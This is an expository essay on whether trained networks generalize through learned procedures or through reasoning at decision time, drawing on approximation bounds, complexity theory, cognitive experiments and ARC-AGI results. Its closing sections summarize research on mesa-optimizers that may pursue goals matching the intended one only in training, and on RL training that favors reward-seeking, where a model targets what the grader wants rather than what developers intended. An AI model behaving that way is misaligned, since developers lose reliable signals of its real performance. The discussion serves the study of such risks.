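An internal optimizer would help with novelty, since it would compute a response to each new situation. But it would still depend on training for the options it considers, its predictions of where each would lead, and the way it scores them. For example, a network that learns to plan routes on maps where every road runs both ways may work perfectly in a city it has never encountered. In a city with one-way streets, it will produce illegal routes because it still treats every road as two-way. If what the network learned is exactly right, as it might be for the rules of chess, the search can work in every position the rules allow. So the concession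 weakens Millidge's conclusion considerably for problems with fixed, learnable rules, but much less for problems where the rules change.

### What a small training error allows

Li and Teng put numbers on the dependence between training and breadth. They start from the Bayesian mixture, the ideal predictor that training approaches, here written $\xi$. Each task $\mu$ has a prior weight $w$, the probability that the task distribution gives to it. A real network $\rho$ falls a little short of the ideal, and the approximation gap $\eta$ is a limit on the shortfall:

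$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\xi \,\|\, \rho) \le \eta.$$

On average, the network's total log-loss on a training sequence is at most $\eta$ bits above the lowest possible. Such an excess can arise because the network uses the same parameters for every input instead of optimizing them for each. *Hybrid predictive coding* calls the resulting excess the "amortisation gap".

Performance on a single task is measured by cumulative squared error, $S$. For each forecast, one takes the difference between the true probability of every possible symbol and the forecast probability, squares the differences and adds them up. $S$ is the expected total over the whole sequence. For example, a forecast of 50–50 when the next of two symbols is certain adds 1/4 + 1/4, or 1/2. Li and Teng proved that

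$$S(\mu,\rho) \le \frac{e \ln 2}{e-1}\left(\log_2 \frac{1}{w} + \frac{\eta}{w}\right),$$

where the constant in front is about 1.10. The first term is the familiar price of not knowing the task in advance, and it grows slowly as tasks become rarer. The second comes from the approximation. Because a task with weight $w$ supplies only that fraction of the training sequences, an average shortfall of $\eta$ bits over all sequences could amount to $\eta/w$ bits on that task alone.

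An $\eta$ of 0.001 bits for a whole sequence is a demanding standard, less than a tenth of the gap of about 0.01 nats in the earlier experiment with coins that change their bias.

| Prior weight of the task | Limit on $S$ with $\eta = 0$ | Limit on $S$ with $\eta = 0.001$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1/32 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| $2^{-10}$ (about 1 in 1,000) | 11 | 12 |
| $2^{-20}$ (about 1 in a million) | 22 | 1,172 |
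| $2^{-30}$ (about 1 in a billion) | 33 | 1.18 million |

For common tasks the approximation hardly matters. It becomes the larger term once a task is rarer than about 1 in 14,000, and from there the limit roughly doubles each time the weight halves. A limit of 1,172 offers little comfort. On a sequence of 256 symbols, even a predictor that was certain and wrong every time would have a squared error of only 512. (The standard limit for an exact mixture is lower than the one in the table, at 14 instead of 22 for a one-in-a-million task, so the contrast is slightly larger than it looks.)

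### How to hide a failure

Li and Teng constructed a predictor designed to fail, and used it to show that this upper limit cannot be lowered by more than a constant factor.

Suppose a task always produces the same sequence, which begins with a prefix that has probability $q$ under the training mixture. Suppose also that a predictor matches the exact mixture except in the $N$ forecasts that follow this prefix, which are all 50–50. Each changed forecast adds at most one bit of loss, and only on the fraction $q$ of training sequences that begin with the prefix, so the average loss rises by at most $qN$. Every run of the task begins with the prefix, so all $N$ bad forecasts occur, and each adds 1/2 to the squared error. $N$ can be as large as $\eta/q$, rounded down, without exceeding the permitted gap.

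With $q = 2^{-20}$ and $\eta = 0.001$, that allows 1,048 ruined forecasts and an error of 524, yet the training loss barely changes. A training run of 100,000 sequences would have about a 91 percent chance of never including the prefix. With $q = 1/32$, by contrast, the permitted gap is too small for the construction to ruin even one forecast.

The construction proves only that some predictor with this training loss fails badly, not that every such predictor does or that gradient descent tends to find the bad ones. A network that had learned a simple general rule might have the same gap and do very well on the rare task, so someone who knows only the training loss cannot tell which kind of network they have. The failing predictor would still be coherent, even though it would pay 50 cents for tickets that are certain to be worthless.

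This result is a problem for the idea of training on every program. Under a universal prior, a task whose shortest program is $K$ bits long has a weight of around $2^{-K}$. Li and Teng proved that for infinitely many computable tasks the extra error can be of order $\eta 2^{K}$, which doubles with each additional bit of program. For a 1,000-bit program and a gap $\eta$ of 0.001 bits, the extra term in the limit is around $10^{298}$, too large to constrain the error on any sequence that could fit in a computer. Solomonoff induction's guarantee for complicated patterns therefore depends on an exactness that no trained network has.

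### Why averages look better

Networks trained in this way still tend to do well on benchmarks. Li and Teng's explanation is that when test tasks have the same probabilities as training tasks, the average extra error from approximation is exactly $S(\xi,\rho)$, the squared error of the network's forecasts relative to the mixture's. This is at most $\eta \ln 2$, or about 0.0007 when $\eta$ is 0.001.

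The ruined predictor is consistent with that figure. If only the one task produces the prefix, the extra error of 524 occurs in one test in 1,048,576, which adds 0.0005 to its average error. The predictor could therefore score almost perfectly on a benchmark that samples tasks the way training did.

Between the average and the single worst task lies the practical case, in which a system meets a different mix of tasks from the one it trained on. Suppose that no task is more than $C$ times as common in the new mix as in the old. The average extra error, compared with an ideal predictor that has the new mix as its prior, is then at most

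$$\ln 2 \left(\sqrt{\log_2 C} + \sqrt{C\eta}\right)^2,$$

which is of order $\log C + C\eta$. With $\eta = 0.001$, the limit is about 2.6 if no task has become more than 10 times as common, 12 for a factor of 1,000 and 903 for a factor of a million. Some of the error comes from having the wrong prior, and even an exact mixture would make it. The rest comes from the approximation, which dominates when the shift is large.

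Changing the universal machine behind a universal prior can also produce a large shift. If the change alters program lengths by up to 20 bits, $C$ can be as large as $4^{20}$, about a trillion.

A task with a prior weight of zero has no finite $C$, and $\eta/w$ is undefined. For such a task, these theorems guarantee nothing.

### New tasks with familiar histories

A defender of general procedures can reply that a network receives only a history, not the task itself, so the procedure should still work on a new task that produces the kinds of history that training covered. The lemma behind Li and Teng's first theorem supports this reply and makes it precise. Its proof requires only a number $c$ above zero such that every sequence is at least $c$ times as probable under the training mixture as under the new task, so the task need not have been in training. The same limit then holds with $c$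 in place of $w$.

A fair coin illustrates both possibilities. If training drew each coin's bias uniformly between 0 and 1, an exactly fair coin had zero probability. Yet the sequences it produces are not unusual for training, because over 100 tosses the mixture gives every sequence at least 0.124 times the probability that a fair coin gives it. The limit on squared error with $\eta = 0.001$ is therefore only about 3.3.

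If training used only coins with biases of 0.1 and 0.9, the mixture would fit a fair coin badly. A sequence of 50 heads and 50 tails, which is normal for a fair coin, would be less probable under the mixture by a factor of more than $10^{22}$. The limit would then be far too large to exclude any behavior. A single toss or a short sequence looks the same under either kind of training, but the whole sequence has to be familiar, and this requirement becomes harder to meet as the sequence grows longer.

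Familiar tasks can also come with unfamiliar inputs. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) tests this with networks that read in a dataset and return Bayesian predictions in one pass. The experimenters multiplied the input values by 1.5, 2 or 3, which made them unlikely under the training distribution, but generated the labels by the same kind of process as in training. The prior was therefore still correct, so the error in a network's predictions came from the updating it had learned. The experimenters measured this error against the exact Bayesian answer under that prior, which they estimated by MCMC, and found that it depended on the inputs the network had trained on.

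Neural networks that statisticians use to infer a simulator's settings have the same weakness. *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) attributes it to training on simulated data, which can make the network's estimates wrong when real observations differ from the simulated ones. The paper proposes adjusting the summary of each new dataset before the network receives it, which requires some extra computation for each dataset but no change to the network.

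### Widening the training

If breadth comes from training, one can try to broaden the training. In Li and Teng's theory, a task's share of training is what matters, however common the task is in the world. Raising a one-in-a-million task to 1 percent of the training sequences would cut the limit from 1,172 to about 7.4, if $\eta$ stayed at 0.001. This is a good argument for synthetic data about rare but important tasks. But such data helps only with tasks that somebody thought to include, and it takes up training that other tasks would have had.

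Li and Teng also consider changing the training objective. If the training data have category labels, one can minimize the loss in the worst category instead of the overall average. Without labels, one can minimize the average of the log-loss raised to a power $p$ of 2 or more, which penalizes rare, very large losses more heavily. This replaces the term $\eta/w$ with its $p$th root, so with $p = 2$ a ratio of about 1,049 becomes about 32. But the limit gains a term that grows slowly with the length of the sequence, and the gap $\eta$ now refers to a different loss. The best predictor under that loss is also no longer the Bayesian mixture, which weakens the original reason for expecting Bayesian updating.

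Another approach is to make the prior part of the input. Ko and Domke (2026), in *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference*, trained a single network to handle different priors, relations between causes and data, and numbers of unknowns. The network receives the observations and a description of the statistical model as a list of components, and returns an approximate posterior. On synthetic and real data, it was competitive with methods that start afresh on each problem, and needed much less computation to run. It is more general than an ordinary network because a changed prior, which would cause errors in an ordinary network, is just a different input. But someone has to write the correct description. The network was also trained on only a sample of descriptions, so Millidge's question comes up again for models with unfamiliar types of components.

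### The same pattern in people

When people judge probabilities, they make two errors that seem to contradict each other. In one experiment, psychologists described a man and asked how likely he was to be an engineer. Some subjects heard that 30 of the 100 people in his group were engineers and others heard that 70 were, but the average answers under the two conditions differed by only five percentage points. The subjects largely neglected the base rate, or prior. In other experiments, subjects who watched someone draw colored chips from a bag relied too heavily on the prior and revised their opinions too little.

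*A theory of learning to infer* (Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues, 2020) explains both errors by amortization. On this account, the brain learns a function from questions to probabilities. The function has limited capacity, and experience tunes it to be accurate on average over the questions a person meets. Common questions get most of the capacity, which can severely reduce accuracy on rare ones. If a question makes up 1 percent of those a person meets, the others together have 99 times as much influence on the function that will answer it.

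The researchers modeled the function as a small neural network. With two hidden units, the network under-reacted to both priors and evidence, much as people do, and with eight units the errors nearly disappeared. A second simulation used the problem of a witness who identifies a cab as green and is right 80 percent of the time. If 15 percent of the city's cabs are green, the probability that the cab was green is 41 percent, and if 85 percent are, it is 96 percent. When the base rate never varied in training, the small network learned to ignore it and did not react when it changed. Networks trained on both base rates did react, though less than Bayes' rule requires. In experiments, people who saw several base rates also gave them more weight.

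The theory predicts that experimenters should be able to produce either error by changing the questions people practise on. Dasgupta's thesis describes the test in detail. The 201 subjects saw a wheel of fortune that selected one of two urns, then a ball drawn from the chosen urn, and had to judge which urn the ball came from. The wheel supplied the prior and the ball the evidence.

For eight blocks of ten trials, one group had informative priors and weak evidence. The wheel selected one urn with a probability of 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, while the balls in each urn were split 50–50 or 60–40. The other group had these numbers swapped. Both groups then faced the same test blocks, some with informative priors and some with informative evidence. All the probabilities were on the screen throughout, so participants didn't need to learn them.

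A regression estimated how much weight each group gave to the prior and the evidence in the test. Bayes' rule gives both a weight of 1.

| | Weight on prior | Weight on evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People who practised with informative priors | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| People who practised with informative evidence | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Network trained with informative priors | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| Network trained with informative evidence | 0.29 | 0.71 |

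Each group relied more on the source that had been useful during practice. The difference between the groups was clear for the evidence (p < 0.001) and less clear for the prior (p = 0.01). For example, suppose the wheel gives the left urn a probability of 0.6, but the ball's color is four times as common in the right urn. The correct probability for the left urn is 0.27. The weights in the table imply an answer of 0.28 from people who had practised with informative evidence and 0.35 from those who had practised with informative priors.

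Because people were randomly assigned to their training, the experiment is good evidence that practice changed how they combine information, even on problems simple enough to solve with Bayes' rule directly. The changes were modest, though. Between the two kinds of training, people's weight on evidence differed by 0.22 and their weight on the prior by 0.10, compared with 0.50 and 0.51 for the small network. People may have had more capacity than a network with a few hidden units, or long experience outside the laboratory may have limited the effect of training. They may also have worked out part of each answer on the spot. Dasgupta suggests that the brain could combine the two methods, using the learned function for a first guess and then improving it by considering a few possibilities specific to the question.

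## The case that some reasoning must be done at decision time

Dasgupta suggests that the brain makes a learned first guess and then works on the particular question. Applied to machines, this means that training should supply good starting points and an agent should then spend time on each new problem it meets. Support for this view comes partly from complexity theory, which places limits on what any amount of preparation can achieve, and partly from systems that perform much better when they keep computing after the problem arrives.

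### Hard inferences in simple networks

A Bayesian network can have a simple structure and still encode a very hard problem. In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that calculating exact probabilities in such networks is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The proof turns logical formulas into networks. In the satisfiability problem (SAT), one has to decide whether some assignment of true and false to $n$ variables makes a formula true. Let a fair coin stand for each variable, add nodes that work out the parts of the formula from the coins, and let a final node $F$ be true when the whole formula is. Then

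$$P(F) = \frac{\text{number of assignments that make the formula true}}{2^n}.$$

Anyone who could calculate $P(F)$ exactly could see whether it is above zero, and therefore whether the formula has a solution.

An agent rarely needs exact probabilities, and simulating many coin tosses gives a decent estimate of $P(F)$. Estimation becomes hard when the agent has to take evidence into account. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that estimating conditional probabilities even roughly is NP-hard. Suppose some method could always estimate them to within a margin smaller than 1/2. We could then use it to estimate the probability that the first coin landed heads, given that $F$ is true. If the estimate is above 1/2, the true probability is above zero, so some solution has heads there. If the estimate is 1/2 or less, the true probability is below one, so some solution has tails there. We fix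 the coin to that value and repeat the process for each remaining coin. If the formula has a solution, this finds one after $n$ estimates, and a quick check confirms it. Answering "1/2" every time already guarantees an error of no more than 1/2, so any better guarantee is NP-hard to provide.

Some distributions are probably easy to sample from even though their probabilities are hard to calculate, as Princeton LIPS notes in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*. But sampling from the conditional distribution would not help an agent here, because a single sample of the coins, given that $F$ is true, would be a solution to the formula.

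### Trained weights as advice

These results apply to a computer that starts from scratch. A trained network has had months of computation before the question arrives, and its weights carry the benefit forward. Complexity theorists study this arrangement under the name of advice. In the definition that Arora and Barak (2007) give in *Computational Complexity*, a machine $M$ receives a question $x$ of length $n$ together with an extra string $\alpha_n$, and must answer in polynomial time:

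$$M(x, \alpha_n) = 1 \iff \text{the answer to } x \text{ is yes}, \quad \text{for every } x \text{ of length } n.$$

The advice can be only polynomially long, and it can depend on the length of the question but not on the question itself. Trained weights resemble advice because training fixes them before anyone knows the question. The definition sets no limit on the work of finding the advice. Arora and Barak describe a problem that no computer can solve in general but that becomes easy with one bit of advice for each question length. Any limit on what advice can achieve therefore also applies to training, however much data and computation the training uses.

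The simplest advice is a table of stored answers. For 300-bit questions, it would need about $2 \times 10^{90}$ entries, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Useful advice has to be more compact, like a procedure. Arora and Barak imagine a government project on the scale of the Manhattan Project that searches for a small circuit able to solve every 3-SAT problem with up to 100,000 variables, then builds it as a chip. A very large training run is a similar kind of project.

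In 1980 Richard Karp and Richard Lipton gave a reason to doubt that this could work at every size. They proved that if polynomial-length advice were enough for all NP problems, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level. This hierarchy classifies increasingly complicated questions. An NP problem, at the first level, is to determine whether a solution exists. A second-level problem might be to determine whether there is a move in a two-player game such that, for every reply, some condition holds. Each further level adds another alternation between "there is" and "for every".

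The proof is close to the idea of amortization. Take the question whether, for every $u$, there is some $v$ that satisfies a condition $\varphi$. Answering it seems to require a new search for each $u$. But if small circuits could solve NP problems, one of them could find the right $v$ for any $u$, so one could ask whether such a circuit $C$ exists:

$$\forall u\, \exists v\; \varphi(u,v) \iff \exists C\, \forall u\; \varphi(u, C(u)).$$

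A device built in advance would replace all the separate searches, reversing the order of "for every" and "there is". Repeating this step would reduce any number of alternations between the two to two. Most complexity theorists find such a collapse implausible, so they take the theorem as evidence that no advice of reasonable length solves every NP problem. If they are right, no training run can produce a network of reasonable size that quickly and correctly answers every question about Bayesian networks.

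In November 2026 Anthropic proved, without relying on any unproven assumption, that circuits limited to addition and multiplication need more than polynomial size to compute the permanent, a function as hard as counting the solutions of an NP problem. Exact Bayesian inference involves the same sort of counting, as the formula for $P(F)$ shows. But the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that the result does not carry over to ordinary circuits, which may be much more powerful.

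### Limits of the complexity argument

Like the earlier results on NP-completeness, the argument concerns only the worst case. The networks in Cooper's proof can encode any logical formula, but the ones a doctor or an engineer needs may be much easier. Fortnow points out in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that neural networks and SAT solvers could still work well on the problems people care about even if P ≠ NP. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he adds that examples of practical problems that still require P = NP are running out. However, many of the tools that solve these problems, including SAT solvers, search for an answer after the problem arrives, so a problem they solve easily can still be too hard to answer immediately.

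The argument shows only that preparation cannot make every hard question quick to answer. On some questions, an agent has to compute for a long time or accept a worse answer. The argument does not show that computing at decision time will succeed, because if P ≠ NP, a computer that starts work when the question arrives will also need more than polynomial time for some questions.

The argument survived a large upset in October 2026, when OpenAI published a 3-SAT algorithm, found by an AI model, that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis held that solving 3-SAT with $n$ variables takes at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some constant $c$ above zero. Apart from a polynomial factor, the new algorithm takes

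$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}$$

steps. The exponent grows slightly more slowly than $n$, but the total still grows much faster than any polynomial. Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the algorithm gives nothing new for some other NP problems, such as finding the shortest tour of a list of cities. It also has no practical effect on 3-SAT. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that it simply tries every possibility on any input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which covers everything that could fit in a computer. P versus NP remains open, and Karp and Lipton's theorem never depended on the refuted hypothesis.

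### A fixed number of steps

Transformers face a more immediate limit, even on problems that are not NP-hard. As Millidge pointed out, their forward pass has a fixed length. Each layer works on all parts of the input at once but needs the output of the layer below, so a model with 100 layers does about 100 rounds of computation before it produces the next token (a word or part of one), however hard the question is. Training changes what happens in each round but not how many rounds there are.

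Suppose a ball is under one of five cups and someone swaps pairs of cups 1,024 times. Following the ball one swap at a time takes 1,024 steps. A team could finish in 10 rounds by combining neighboring swaps in pairs, then combining the results in pairs until one remains. Doubling the list of swaps adds a round, so any fixed number of rounds is too few for a long enough list. A transformer layer can combine more than two items at a time, but complexity theorists conjecture that no fixed number of layers can solve this problem for lists of every length.

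Other problems seem hard to parallelize at all. Arora and Barak give the example of linear programming, which computers can do in polynomial time but for which nobody knows a good parallel method. This matters for coherent choice because finding a Dutch book is a linear programming problem. Given a list of possible outcomes and an agent's prices for various bets, the task is to find a combination of bets that loses the agent money in every outcome. A single pass through a fixed stack of layers probably cannot do this reliably once the list is long enough.

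Written reasoning removes the fixed limit in the way Millidge described, by feeding the model's output back in as input. If a 100-layer model writes 10,000 tokens before answering, it can perform up to a million rounds of computation in sequence. The text also holds intermediate results, such as the current position of the ball. For any polynomial-time computation, some setting of a transformer's weights could in principle carry it out with enough written steps, but a trained model may still use its extra steps badly.

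### Refining a learned guess

A system can also keep working on a problem without writing out its reasoning. *Iterative Amortized Inference* (Marino, Yue and Mandt, 2018) studied one way to do this, using variational autoencoders. A variational autoencoder has a network that generates data, such as images, from a few hidden variables, and an encoder that estimates the hidden variables behind a given image. A standard encoder makes its estimate in one pass, which leaves an amortization gap like the one described earlier.

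To narrow it, Marino and colleagues trained a network to improve estimates repeatedly. At each step the network receives the current estimate $\lambda_t$ and the gradient of $\mathcal{L}$, the measure of an estimate's quality for the image $x$:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = f_\phi\big(\lambda_t, \nabla_\lambda \mathcal{L}(x, \lambda_t)\big).$$

Training produces the rule $f_\phi$, which uses a gradient computed from the new image. The method beat standard encoders on several image and text benchmarks.

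Mittal and colleagues applied the same idea to whole tasks. They describe a learner as $f_\gamma(x, g_\varphi(D))$, where $g$ processes the task's dataset $D$ and $f$ uses the result to answer a question $x$. In parametric amortization, which includes learned optimizers, people choose the form of $f$, and training produces $g$, which sets the parameters of $f$. In implicit amortization, which includes in-context learning, training produces $f$, and $g$ only passes the data along. Explicit amortization trains both. In the example of motion on different planets, $f$ would contain the laws of motion and $g$ would estimate the strength of gravity.

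Their iterative versions read the task's examples in small batches and revise the answer after each batch. The researchers tested whether this helped on kinds of images absent from training. The table gives the percentage of images that the implicit version misclassified. With one step, the implicit version is ordinary in-context learning.

| Images in training | Images in the test | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps |
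|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Handwritten digits | 24.9 | 12.4 | 9.7 |
| Handwritten digits | Clothing | 31.9 | 26.1 | 24.2 |
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 29.1 | 16.9 | 15.7 |
| ImageNet photographs | CIFAR-10 photographs | 19.4 | 15.0 | 15.9 |
| ImageNet photographs | CIFAR-100 photographs | 73.9 | 59.4 | 54.2 |

Extra steps also helped on unfamiliar images, though often less. Ten steps cut the error of the network trained on digits by 61 percent on digits and 24 percent on clothing. But each step also used a new batch of examples, so the improvement comes from more data as well as more computation.

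More steps did not always help. In another experiment, the network had to arrange 20 variables so that causes came before their effects. When the experimenters changed the functions that linked the variables, the error fell from 0.51 after one step to 0.33 after five, then rose to 0.61 after ten. The error may have risen because training rewarded each step only for its immediate improvement on familiar tasks.

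The learned starting point still helped. In a speed test, the standard optimizer Adam reached a loss of 112 after 100 steps from a random start, while MAML, which starts from learned weights, reached 44.7. Each took about 0.4 seconds. A parametric model that Mittal and colleagues trained reached about 16 in a single step, which took 0.05 seconds. In their regression tests, further steps reduced the error of such a model from 16.3 to 0.3.

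### Search and further training

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, combined a learned guess with search. Its network looked at a position $s$ and gave each possible move $a$ a probability $P(s,a)$, along with an estimate of who would win. The program then explored possible continuations, always following the move with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}.$$

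Here $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has tried the move, $Q(s,a)$ is the average estimate for the positions the move led to, and $c$ is a constant. At first the network's probabilities largely determine which moves the search tries. As the search tries a move more often, the second term shrinks and the choice depends increasingly on what the search found.

With five seconds per move, the full program had an Elo rating of 5,185. The network alone, playing the move it rated most probable, had a rating of 3,055. Under the Elo formula, that 2,130-point gap means the network alone would win about one game in 210,000 against the full program. The network had trained for 40 days to predict the results of the same kind of search, yet search at decision time still added a great deal. But the size of the benefit depends on the game and the network. The chess transformer described earlier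 came within about 400 points of its engine without any search.

Test-time training changes the network's weights for each new problem. The system turns the problem's few worked examples into a small training set, for instance by hiding one example at a time and trying to predict it from the others. It trains briefly on this set, attempts the problem and then discards the changes. Ekin Akyürek and colleagues at MIT tried this in 2024 on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles about colored grids in which a few examples illustrate a hidden rule. A language model with eight billion parameters solved 53 percent of the public validation puzzles, and the extra training raised accuracy by up to sixfold.

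### Chollet's measure of intelligence

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created ARC-AGI, argued in 2019 that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can produce skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills from limited experience, on tasks that neither the system nor its developers prepared for. A program with a stored answer to every chess position would play chess perfectly but have no intelligence in this sense. On this account, amortized knowledge may help a system acquire new skills, but it is not itself intelligence.

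The ARC-AGI tests are therefore designed to measure learning on new problems that need little prior knowledge. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, was released in March 2026 and consists of unfamiliar turn-based games with no instructions. Players have to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan a solution. People can solve all of the games, but the best models of the time solved almost none. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.3 percent at a cost of $5,200, according to an early leaderboard on Elektrine. Its successor, GPT-5.5, scored 0.43 percent, according to the blogger ddxgz.

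Later models scored much higher. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of up to 99.9 percent. ARC Prize, the organization behind the tests, used two setups. In the standard one, the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. In the other, it also kept its earlier reasoning, and software condensed long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Notes only | Earlier reasoning kept |
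|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

When the model had only notes, it mostly scored higher with more reasoning, although it did better with none than with a little. When it kept its earlier work, the effort setting hardly affected its score. In both setups, the maximum setting cost the least, perhaps because a model that thinks harder about each move wastes fewer moves.

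Astra's notes show that it wrote down the rules of each game in a compact notation of its own, tracked objects and coordinates, and planned sequences of actions. When ARC Prize also let it run code, it built small programs for particular games. In a maze with guards, for example, it wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to model the patrols, and it checked its predictions against what happened. *Tycho*, an entry by Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, used a similar method in July 2026. It built a runnable model of each game, tried to falsify the model and used it to plan. It solved every game in the public demonstration set for $2,986, although developers can study those games in advance.

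These results support the view that novel problems need reasoning at decision time, but they also show how much that reasoning depends on training. GPT-5.4 scored 0.3 percent even at a high reasoning setting, so time to think was not enough. The later model had learned to use that time far better. ARC Prize cautions that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

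Efficiency depends on the measure. When Astra kept its earlier reasoning and ran at maximum effort, it needed fewer actions than the median successful human on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. By that measure, it learned from less experience than people did. But people were cheap, since ARC Prize paid them about $12.78 per attempted game, plus $5 for each one they completed. Electricity equal to the energy a person's brain used in a 90-minute session would cost about 0.6 cents.

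### Paying again for each decision

The obvious objection is that reasoning at decision time brings back the computation that amortization was meant to remove. A driver about to hit something has no time to reason at length, and an agent that makes millions of small decisions cannot practically run a search for each. Longer reasoning also has diminishing returns. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that scores typically level off as models get more time to reason.

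A defender can reply that most decisions are routine, so a system could answer those from training and work out only the unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues' statistical workflow did this, and the example at the start showed how much this can save. A system can also train on the answers it works out, as AlphaGo Zero did, so that it doesn't have to work them out again.

The reply depends on recognizing unfamiliar cases. Suppose that one decision in ten is novel, and that a detector catches 90 percent of the novel ones but also flags 5 percent of the rest. The system does the computation-heavy reasoning on 13.5 percent of all decisions, and in another 1 percent it misses the novelty and answers with a habit that may not fit. A good detector is hard to build because low probability is not a reliable sign of novelty. Almost every long history is improbable, even one from a familiar task. The detector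 has to compare a case's probability with what is normal for familiar cases, and that baseline also comes from training.

For some problems, a system can check its answer instead of judging whether the problem is novel. A proposed solution to a logical formula is easy to test, so the system can try its learned guess and search only if the guess fails. The same approach can confirm that a set of probabilities is coherent, because every coherent set has a short certificate that a network could learn to propose. If the proposed certificate fails, the probabilities may be incoherent or the network may have guessed badly. A Dutch book would prove incoherence, but confirming that it loses money in all $2^n$ possible cases can itself be a hard problem. The system then has to decide how long to keep searching without knowing whether a valid certificate exists.

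## Whether networks learn a procedure or store solutions

The mildest form of novelty is a new task of a familiar kind. Suppose a network trains on thousands of regression problems, each with its own coefficients, and then receives a few examples generated by coefficients that never occurred in training. It might estimate the new coefficients from the examples, or it might use whichever of its stored coefficients fit the examples best.

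If training keeps drawing on the same finite set of tasks, the Bayesian argument for general procedures implies that the predictor with the lowest possible loss is the mixture over exactly those tasks, so a perfectly trained network would give no weight to any others. A network that can handle new coefficients therefore predicts its training data slightly worse than the ideal would. If real networks do learn general procedures in such cases, the cause must be something the ideal leaves out, such as limited capacity, limited data or the order in which networks learn things.

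### Dividing a fixed budget

Evan Hubinger and colleagues proposed a reason of this sort in 2019. They treated training as having a fixed budget of optimization power, a loose term for how much it can improve the network's behavior. Training can spend the budget on tuning the network for each task separately, or on building an optimizer into the network that then does some of the work on every task. Let $P$ be the whole budget, $N$ the number of tasks that need different responses, $x$ the amount spent on the built-in optimizer, and $f(x)$ the power that this optimizer contributes to each task. The best division is

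$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x} \left[\frac{P - x}{N} + f(x)\right].$$

The tasks share the tuning, but each one gets the full benefit of the optimizer, so only the first term shrinks as $N$ grows. Suppose the budget is 1,000 and $f(x) = \sqrt{x}$, so that putting more of it into the optimizer has diminishing returns.

| Number of tasks | Best amount to spend on the optimizer | Power per task | Power per task from tuning alone |
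|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 500.5 | 500 |
| 10 | 25 | 102.5 | 100 |
| 40 | 400 | 35 | 25 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 31.6 | 10 |

Hubinger and colleagues called this a toy model. It assumes that tuning for one task never helps with another, which exaggerates the advantage of an optimizer when tasks have a lot in common. Nobody knows the shape of $f$ for a real network, and it would stay near zero in a network too small to run an optimizer. The formula also does not specify what the built-in optimizer aims at. Hubinger and colleagues worried mainly that it might pursue a goal that only happens to match the intended one on the training tasks.

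### The strategy that variety favors

Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward, makes that worry more concrete. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during such training. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across many training environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which the model works out what the grader wants and does that, whether or not the developers intended it.

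A blog post that preceded the framework, *Physics of RL*, explains the mechanism with a simple model. The expected reward in one environment is

$$J = p\,s + (1-p)\,l,$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model reasons about reward during an attempt, $s$ is its expected reward when it does, and $l$ is its expected reward when it relies on habits suited to that environment. Either way of working can in principle reach a perfect score. Each improves in proportion to how often the model uses it, so a rare strategy improves slowly at first.

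Suppose that $p$ is 0.001, $s$ is 0.6 and $l$ is 0.4. If each quantity is a sigmoid (an S-shaped function) of an underlying parameter, gradient ascent on $J$ raises the parameter for $p$ at a rate of $p(1-p)(s-l)$, or about 0.0002. It raises the parameter for local habits at a rate of $(1-p)\,l(1-l)$, or about 0.24, which is 1,200 times faster. In a single environment, the habits would probably catch up long before reward-seeking became common. Suppose also that reward-seeking carries over fully from one environment to the others, while local habits do not carry over at all. With 1,200 environments, the pushes toward reward-seeking add up to match the push on each set of habits. If $p$ started at 0.0001, matching that push would take 12,000 environments.

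Simulations in *Physics of RL* follow a similar pattern. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments are needed for it to become dominant, and the relationship is roughly linear on a log-log plot. The pattern also held when environments differed from one another, provided that reward-seeking gave an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as local skills. *Physics of RL* calls some of its assumptions unrealistic, including that attempts divide strictly into two types and that no skill helps with both. A reader of the post added that arithmetic, which is not a form of reward-seeking, probably generalizes across environments too. Varied environments favor any skill that transfers and earns reward, and that could be an honest skill.

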